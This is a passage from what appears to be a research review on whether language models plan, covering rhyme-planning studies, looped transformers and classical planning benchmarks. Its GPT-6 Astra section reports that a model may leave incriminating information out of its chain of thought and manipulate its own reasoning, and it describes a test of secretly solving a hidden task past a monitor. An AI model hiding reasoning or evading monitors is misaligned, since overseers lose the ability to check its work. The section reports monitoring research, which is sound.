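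To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Backward planning would also require the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under the edit and had the edited model finish them. It produced the new rhyme no more often than when it finished the original lines. When the unedited models finished the lines written under the edit, they still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

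The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it began the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to prose, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. But few attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and prepared for it.

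Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in January 2026, after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme and over lines ending in another, then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. An edit towards words that rhyme with "light" changed one model's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

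To measure backward planning, they gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and had the model complete it. With no first line to rhyme with, the model could favour the right sound only because of the words already in the second line. Every model favoured that sound more often than chance, and lines written under the edit led to the new rhyme about as often as unedited lines led to the original. In a separate question-answering test, edits towards a different answer also changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters or below.

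The two studies set different standards. A model passes the test in *What's the plan?* if the second line makes the intended rhyme even slightly more likely than chance. The Qwen-3 study tested whether the line gave further help to a model already aiming for the new rhyme, and that test could easily miss a weak effect. Shared subject matter may also explain part of the positive result, since a first line about the night tends to lead to a second line about the night, which may then end in "light" without any planning for the sound. Together, the results suggest that even small models write lines that favour the intended rhyme, but the evidence that they build the line around a chosen word is weak.

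### Where the plan is

Both studies changed the rhyme by editing the model's activations at the end of the first line, but editing them at the line's last word is a weak test of planning. If the activations there indicate that the line ended in "pain" instead of "sick", the model should switch to the new rhyme even if it only looks back at that word when it is about to write the rhyming word. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from an earlier word.

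*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) compared the two positions in three families of models. It replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the generated line switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
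| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break, though probes could read it there in the largest model of every family. In the Gemma model, five attention heads moved most of this information from the last word to the line break, around layer 30 of 62. The rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but a larger test using averaged activations, as *What's the plan?* did, gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

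This doesn't settle which models plan. A model could form and keep its plan at the last word, where edits at the line break would miss it. Conversely, the largest Gemma model might store only the required sound at the line break. The experiment measured the final rhyme, not whether the preceding words prepared for it.

Size alone can't explain the difference. Maar and colleagues found that edits at the line break also work well on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, but have almost no effect on Llama 3 with 70 billion. Gemma models split a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. Having a separate token for the line break could make it easier for the model to store information there, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split them too.

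### More than one path

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025). They compressed the activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

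In the grammar, where most constraints are local, the activations before the first output held the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten places after it. On short paths, the activations held more information about the second node the model would have to find than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as other networks do on star graphs.

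They also gave the models graphs with two correct paths and a decoy. Even when a model took one correct path, its earlier activations held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was about 1.5. This shows that the models distinguish the other correct path from the decoy, but not that they compare the two correct paths. The measure is a correlation, and nobody edited the model's representation of the other path to see whether its choice changed.

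*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily such evidence can mislead. If only two options are possible, a probe that detects the one the model will choose can also identify the other by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of small symbolic worlds in which the model's choice stayed the same while the path it didn't take changed. A probe identified the changed path 52.1% of the time, not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An earlier probe in the same study had also failed, with 2% accuracy compared with 19.5% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. As Sion notes, these failures don't prove that the model ignored the alternatives, since a different probe might have found them.

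### What emerges, and how suddenly

Planning emerges in all these language models in the sense that the signs of it arose from general training, with no planning procedure built in. As the models get larger, though, they seem to gain a collection of separate skills. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. The Qwen-3 models likewise use different mechanisms for articles and for couplets.

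If planning is a collection of skills, that would explain why models vary so much in how far ahead they plan. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 can plan one word ahead and occasionally a short phrase, but it doesn't reliably plan a whole line of verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a whole line at least some of the time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their errors. If so, they should learn to plan in common and useful cases first.

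Most of the increases are gradual. Replacing the last word's activations changed the rhyme in 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63% and 76% of cases across the six Qwen3 sizes. In Gemma 3, probes at the line break outperformed probes at the next token by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. Success on "an" also rose smoothly once it began, and models that often failed already had the features behind it. A pass-or-fail test would have made the ability look more sudden than it was.

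The exception is the use of the line break in Gemma 3, which rises from 0% at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. This may be a real jump, but Gemma 3 has no model between those sizes, and the result from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model counts against a fixed threshold. Training matters as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that models scored higher on their planning measures after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

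The type of training may matter even more for longer plans. A model trained with rewards for its own complete answers has to continue from any mistake it makes, such as writing "a" before "accountant", while teacher forcing replaces the mistake with the correct word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that training with rewards therefore encourages planning more strongly, but doesn't test this. If it does, the weak long-range planning in Qwen-3 is a poor guide to larger models with more of this training.

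## Do looped language models use extra loops to plan?

A standard language model sends each token through its layers once, so it has to finish any look-ahead for that token by the top layer. A looped model can send the token through its layers again. It's hard to tell from ordinary text whether a model uses the extra passes to plan, and the clearest evidence comes from much smaller networks trained on mazes.

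### Larger mazes, more iterations

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks to mark the path through a maze. Each network applied one block of layers repeatedly. After training on small mazes, the networks did better on larger ones if they ran for more iterations than they had in training.

Extra iterations stopped helping after a while, and many more made the answers much worse. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) named this failure "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and made two changes to prevent it. First, they gave the network a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration, because the original networks saw it only at the start and their internal record of it could degrade. Second, they started some of the training from a state that the network had already worked on for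 a random number of iterations, so that it could not learn steps tied to a particular iteration number. Networks trained this way on 9-by-9 mazes could solve 59-by-59 mazes, and extra iterations no longer ruined a finished answer.

The training mazes had no loops, so only one path joined the start to the goal. A very simple procedure solves such mazes without comparing routes. It closes every square that has just one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until only the path is left. Larger mazes need more rounds of this, so a network using the procedure could look as if it had learned to search for longer when the problem is bigger.

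In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson and colleagues (2024) tested how general the learned procedure was. Networks that did well on larger mazes did much worse when the mazes contained loops. In training, the start was always at a dead end, and the networks also did much worse when it wasn't. Closing dead ends would fail on mazes with loops but would work with the new starts, so the networks had probably learned something narrower than that method. Some networks never settled into one internal state and cycled between several, even when their answer was right. The maze results are good evidence that recurrence lets a learned procedure run for longer, but much weaker evidence that the procedure is planning.

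### Tiny recursive models

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) revived interest in small recurrent networks. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, the model found the shortest path in about three quarters of a set of hard 30-by-30 mazes and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It has a fast recurrent part that updates several times for each update of a slow one. An outer loop around both parts feeds the network's state back in for up to 16 rounds, and training corrects the answer after every round.

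The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, found that the hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered little. Replacing it with an ordinary transformer lowered the score from 39.0% to 35.7%. Correcting the answer over many rounds instead of one raised the score from 19% to 39%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design further in *Less is More*. The Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network f, which holds the puzzle x, a current answer y and a scratch state z. It repeats two updates:

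z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z), once

It goes through this cycle three times per round, which amounts to 42 layers in sequence. Removing or changing one part at a time had these effects on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4% |
| Four layers, half as many updates of z | 79.5% |
| Two cycles, with two updates of z in each | 73.7% |
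| Training signal sent back through the last updates only | 56.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |

Training only the end of the recursion, a shortcut that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had used to save memory, reduced accuracy the most. Using fewer repetitions also reduced it. So the repetition matters, but mainly when training covers all of it. Sudoku is a limited test of planning, since the order in which a player fills the squares doesn't affect the solution. The mazes are closer to planning, and the smaller model also did better on them, scoring 85.3%.

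### How a looped language model works

Most looped language models have three parts. A few entry layers P turn the text into a representation e. A block of layers R then runs T times, and some exit layers C turn the final state into a prediction of the next token:

e = P(text)
h(t) = R(h(t−1), e), for t = 1, …, T
prediction = C(h(T))

The model receives e again on every loop, so the state h doesn't have to preserve the whole prompt. The same fix stopped the maze networks from losing the maze. Unlike the DRC, which carries the state from its internal ticks into the next move, these models usually restart the loop for each token, though they can still read what they computed at earlier tokens.

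Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, the best-known model of this kind, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two entry layers, a looped block of four layers and two exit layers. Training varied the number of loops randomly around an average of 32, and a run with 32 loops passes through 132 layers in sequence. Scores on easy tests levelled off after a few loops, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, kept rising for longer.

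*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times, with no separate entry or exit layers. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Comparing models by parameter count favors looped models, though, because each loop takes as much computation as the same number of new layers without adding parameters.

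### What one more loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, removed that advantage. In the main part of their study, they trained 116 models that all passed each token through 20 layers: two on entry, two on exit and 16 in between. The middle 16 were either all different, or a block of eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. The models' errors in predicting text fitted a rule in which running a block r times makes it worth r^φ blocks. If φ were 1, a loop would be as good as new layers, and if φ were 0 it would add nothing. They measured 0.46, so four loops make a block worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 blocks. For their 20-layer models the rule works out roughly as follows:

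| Loops | Different layers | Layers run per token | Worth, in ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

A four-loop model with 410 million parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. The gap did not close in a pair of models trained with about 20 times as much computation as the largest in the main study.

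Sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, a common way to save computation, lowered the exponent φ to 0.38, which fits the Sudoku result. Carrying several parallel streams of activations from loop to loop raised it to 0.65.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to planning, because most words in a text require no planning. Task scores are more informative, and loops improve them far more on some tasks than on others. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained looped models in the styles of Ouro and Huginn, each with 730 million parameters. They also trained two ordinary models, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same number of layers in sequence, and therefore four times as many parameters.

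| Test | 28 layers, run once | 28 layers, run four times | 8 entry, 12 run eight times, 8 exit | 112 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 34.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 55.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |

With entry and exit layers, looping closed 94% of the gap between the two ordinary models on school maths but only 25% on trivia, roughly as expected if loops supply computing steps and parameters store facts. Both looped models ran 112 layers per token, so the second scored better because of where its loop sits. The researchers suggest that separate entry and exit layers leave the repeated block free to refine the state.

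Feeding the input back in raised the mixed-reasoning score from 48.3 to 54.9 but lowered the competition maths score from 32.8 to 29.2. Using separate fast and slow states, the idea behind the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, did not reliably improve scores here either.

A model can also use the extra pass between words. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that feed each token's high-level state into the computation of the next. In two such models, inserting one unwritten "thought token" between consecutive words gave 67% and 81% of the benefit of doubling the number of layers, with about 48% fewer parameters than the deeper models.

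### Why more loops can make things worse

If a looped model worked like the improved maze networks, a user could get it to solve harder problems by running more loops. But Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that Ouro's accuracy on school maths peaks and then collapses as the number of loops increases. To see why, they trained a single layer to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran it for more.

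The outcome depended on where the layer rescales its activations to keep them in a normal range. Most language models rescale the input to each computation, then add the result to a running total without rescaling the total. With that design, the total kept growing until the answers failed. Rescaling the total as well kept it bounded, but it then settled on values that gave poor answers. Adding entry and exit layers fixed neither problem. Varying the number of loops during training greatly helped one of the designs.

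The researchers proposed a training method, STARS, to make the model settle at a stable fixed point, a state h* that another loop leaves unchanged and that nearby states move towards. Suppose each loop multiplies a small error by 0.9. After 20 loops, 12% of the error is left. If the factor is 1.1, the error is almost seven times as large. STARS estimates this kind of factor during training and penalises the model when it is too large. With eight loops, the original Ouro's score on school maths fell 20.5% from its peak, while the STARS version's fell only 8.3%, and the peak itself rose by 4%. STARS mostly prevents damage from extra loops. Once a model reaches a fixed point, its state stops changing, so further loops neither harm nor help it.

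Too many loops can make a model much worse at coding. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter coding model on 18 trillion tokens each, and tested each version with the number of loops it had in training. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software faults, the version that ran its layers once scored 43.0, the one that ran them twice scored 64.4, and the one that ran them three times scored 27.6.

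This model's limit of one useful extra loop does not apply to language models in general. To save time, the model computes its loops in parallel by giving each token the previous loop's state for the token before it instead of its own. The researchers found that this mismatch stays about the same at every loop, while the useful change shrinks after the second. From the third loop on, the harm from the mismatch outweighs the benefit of another loop. Ordinary looping has no such mismatch, and Huginn ran 32 loops without a comparable collapse.

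Another reason for disappointing results is that most tokens don't need extra loops. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added loops to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters after its main training. An Ouro-style second pass hardly changed the prediction for 52% of tokens and made it worse for 22%. On competition maths problems, each doubling of computation through longer answers helped the looped models more than the ordinary one, but they were still less accurate for the same amount of computation.

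The researchers then trained a small extra component to decide after each pass whether a token needed another. This reversed the result, and the model beat the ordinary one by about 3.4 points at equal computation. With up to eight passes allowed, it used only 2.4 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model, and its average over ten tests rose from 37.7 to 42.5. If planning happens at a few decisive points, such as the first node of a star graph, deciding token by token is a sensible way to allocate computation to it. But the component learns only from whether another pass improves the next-token prediction, and a model can improve that prediction without planning.

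### Does anything like a plan improve from loop to loop?

There is very little evidence on whether large looped language models use extra loops to plan. Nearly all the tests so far cover maths, knowledge or code. Extra loops could raise a maths score by improving arithmetic, recall of the right method or planning, and the models often write out their working as well.

Small networks come closer to planning. Xu and Sato trained looped models on reachability and showed that training can make loops useful for following paths through a graph. That isn't enough for planning in the sense used here, because the task only requires determining whether a route exists, and the models had no other training that might have interfered with learning it.

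Two studies looked at what changes inside Huginn as it loops, and neither found a plan. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found limited evidence that intermediate results appear before the final answer in arithmetic problems. Extra loops brought only small gains, far short of what written reasoning achieves. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, tracked the scores that Huginn and Ouro gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, a task that involves no sequence of actions. The scores can keep changing after the preferred option has settled, partly because all the options rise or fall together, so changes between loops don't show that a model is still weighing alternatives.

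No study appears to have tested a looped language model the way Bush and colleagues tested the DRC. They read its plan after each tick, watched the plan change when it ran into an obstacle, and edited it to change the DRC's behaviour. Rhyming couplets would be a natural place to start. If loops help a model plan, the rhyme word should become easier to decode at the line break from one loop to the next, and the model should sometimes replace an unworkable choice with a better one before it writes any of the second line.

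### The GPT-6 Astra debate

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when the news site The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that looping, or "recurrent depth", is used in only part of the model's architecture.

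The alarm was about monitoring written reasoning, since a model that can compute more between written tokens has less need to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had already listed a move towards reasoning in a model's internal activations as one of four threats to this kind of monitoring. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics objected more to the precedent than to the amount of looping. They want no company to give up any readable reasoning for performance, because competitors may then go further.

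OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, the company referred him back to the same post. A stack as deep as GPT-4's run twice would fit that description, as would a somewhat deeper stack with no loops. Either would be a modest increase in opaque serial depth, a measure Sheffield and colleagues proposed in November, compared with a model that loops hundreds of times or never turns its internal state into text. A factor of two is still not negligible. In the best case that theory allows, doubling the depth lets a model search vastly larger graphs, although trained models come nowhere near this.

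The debate assumed more than OpenAI's documents confirm. The *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, doesn't mention recurrence. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and long chains of thought but doesn't specify the architecture. The only evidence for the reported use of loops is therefore one anonymous source and the absence of a denial.

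The documents do confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has better control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The system card also reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models had to solve competition maths problems without written reasoning. Astra could solve half of the problems at a difficulty the institute rates at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This is the most relevant published figure because it measures what the model can do in its activations alone. The institute warns that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

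Added loops would be expected to produce such a jump, but other changes could produce it too. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) attributes models' much greater intelligence without written reasoning to better pretraining. The essay gives two further reasons why monitoring is getting less reliable: models now mix their reasoning with tool use and conversation, which developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. None of the three reasons is recurrence, and Pachocki had also written, in a post reproduced by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, that the trend had causes "not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account and has published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

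Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also doubts that loops are the reason Astra writes less before it answers. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese edition of his article, gives his explanation that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. He points out that one GPT-5.6 model, Luna, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concludes that Sol's reasoning is hidden. This is a fair objection to treating short reasoning as evidence of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't explain the maths result, where neither model could write anything down.

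Another test in the system card suggests that Astra still has to write out its harder reasoning, and that its computation between tokens can't replace this. OpenAI gave Astra programming tasks and told it to secretly solve a maths problem at the same time, choosing problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see everything it wrote and did always detected the secret work.

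Astra's abilities are not proof of what recurrence can do, because far more than the architecture changed between Sol and Astra. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model works out unfamiliar puzzles. Astra also improved at writing, coding and drawing with a mouse. On its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Pachocki attributes progress over the years mainly to more computing power.

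To credit recurrence for any planning Astra does, researchers would need to compare Astra with a model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation but without loops. Schwethelm and colleagues made that comparison with small models, and the looped ones were worse at predicting text. A company might still choose loops because they save memory, or because they help with reasoning more than with prediction. If OpenAI has trained such a pair of models at Astra's scale, it hasn't published the result.

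## How far does written reasoning make language models planners?

A language model that reads back its own written reasoning has a kind of recurrence, even if its layers contain no loop. On the small Sokoban level, it could write down why pushing A up fails, use that conclusion to write out the detour one position at a time, and then choose the detour. That would be planning, and even search, although no single forward pass would have to look more than a step or two ahead.

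Each token of written reasoning carries little information, at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, while the DRC passes thousands of numbers from one move to the next. But the text stays unchanged once written, and the model can reread any earlier line.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how much written reasoning helps on a task made of simple steps. Each step looks up a value and combines it with the result so far. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, failed when one answer required more than six steps. Writing the steps down raised the limit considerably. On this task, larger size did little to make up for the lack of written steps. However, the models did not have to work out what each step should do, so the task tests execution more than planning.

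### The case that language models can't plan

PlanBench, published by Valmeekam and colleagues in 2023, is a benchmark of tasks from classical planning. In classical planning, a program called a planner receives an exact description of the goal and the possible actions, including their conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, the task is to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks one block at a time. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses 500 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems and 285 of its logistics problems, plus versions of both that disguise the names of things. Disguising the names doesn't change which plans work, but some early language models could solve none of the disguised problems.

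Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving roughly suitable plans from memory rather than working out how actions change the world. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who helped create PlanBench, and his colleagues argued that language models can't produce correct plans unaided because they lack an internal model of the world. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions as the pessimistic start of a debate that has since moved on.

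Kambhampati's proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with an external checker that tests each plan the model suggests and rejects those that fail. Checking is easy in these domains, since a program only has to carry out the actions and test whether they reach the goal. The pair can plan reliably even if the model alone can't. If a model is right one time in five and its attempts are independent, a perfect checker will find a correct plan within ten attempts 89% of the time.

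### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, developers were training models specifically to reason in writing before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested some of these models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were Blocksworld and a checker-jumping puzzle.

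Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. With the same number of tokens, the non-reasoning models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Neither kind solved any of the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

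The replies mostly criticized the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the study had penalized models for failing impossible puzzles. A full Hanoi solution also takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out more than 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures.

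Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but the models' accuracy still collapsed. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. With eight disks, they typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, addressed the two complaints separately with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that answer length no longer mattered, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of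 moves work.

Failures on the Tower of Hanoi are weak evidence about planning, because a simple rule determines every move and the model has no alternatives to compare. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that giving models the algorithm didn't help, but one would expect this if the models already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out. For the checkers puzzle, they supplied an exhaustive search with backtracking, which would be laborious to carry out by hand.

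In the transcripts, Claude usually wrote out several wrong solutions to moderately hard puzzles before it reached a right one, so it was generating plans, evaluating them and choosing between them. But it sometimes evaluated them badly. In a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs, it wrongly rejected three openings as against the rules, then accepted a plan that broke one. Claude was searching, but with a faulty checker, and Kambhampati wanted to supply the checker from outside the model.

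### Matching the classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder tasks than PlanBench's in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), a study they extended in 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas theirs have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program verified every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

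To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
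| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

This refutes the claim that language models can't produce correct plans unaided. Their lead over the three classical planners is less secure, because those planners have different strengths. Using the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

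The totals also combine very different results across domains. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. A model can therefore produce a valid plan of several hundred steps with great accuracy but little search. In Sokoban, where a bad push may be impossible to undo, Gemini solved a third of the tasks and Scorpion Maidu nearly half. Gemini did worst relative to the planners in Rovers, where it solved about half as many tasks as they did.

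Gemini's reasoning shows that, even with the names scrambled, it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved there only from 141 to 134. That loss of seven tasks was the same as in the four domains it recognised. This is good evidence that the model can plan from an unfamiliar description.

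The models needed far more hardware than classical planners. A classical planner typically solves a task in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners are also much better when a task requires the shortest plan.

### Size or training?

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205. With scrambled names, they solved 0, 0 and 152. GPT-5 is the only one of the three that OpenAI trained to reason in writing before it answers, and Corrêa and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the improvement.

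The series can't confirm this, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large the models are, and each new one also had different training data and methods. GPT-5 also wrote far more before answering, so the effect of reasoning training combines changes in the model itself with the extra computation it used on each task. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test models of several sizes, each with and without reasoning training, all using the same number of tokens.

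The Apple study compared versions of the same underlying models with and without written reasoning. The reasoning versions did better on moderately hard puzzles even with equal numbers of tokens, so that gain didn't require a larger model. But Google's Gemini models all reason in writing, and the number of tasks they solved still rose from 161 for version 2.5 to 233 for 3 and 245 for 3.1. Something besides the introduction of written reasoning must have produced that improvement, whether larger models, better data or more training of the same kind. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what language models can now do.

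### Shortest plans and unfamiliar words

Bohnet and colleagues examined whether Gemini 3 Pro finds efficient plans. They used a kind of Blocksworld problem that resembles a star graph, with the table at the centre and each tower as an arm. The model reads the positions of the blocks in random order and has to work out which ones cover each goal block. If d(b) blocks lie on top of goal block b, and there are g goal blocks, the shortest plan has

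2 · (sum of d(b) over all goal blocks) + 2(g − 1)

actions. Moving a covering block to the table takes two, and so does placing each goal block after the first. For two goal blocks under seven and three others, that makes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22.

In the three main sets, Gemini solved 43 of 124 problems, and 38 of its plans were as short as possible. (Its success rate on one of these sets is given as about 58% in the text, but the detailed results list 14 valid plans out of 43.) LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solved 14 of the 124. It had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, so its result is weak evidence of what classical planners can do.

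The model wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the optimal plan, whatever the type of problem. This suggests that it worked through the plan one step at a time. Summaries of its reasoning support this, since they show the model listing the blocks above each goal block and then clearing them in order. In the set where every aspect of the problem was made harder at once, five of the 17 failed plans had exactly the right length, so the model may have had the right plan but made a mistake in a detail.

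Gemini found short plans because clearing each tower separately is optimal in these problems. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in every tower, so that the order of the work mattered, Gemini solved 18 of 50 problems but found the shortest plan for only five. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. A model that compared alternative plans thoroughly should have found shorter ones.

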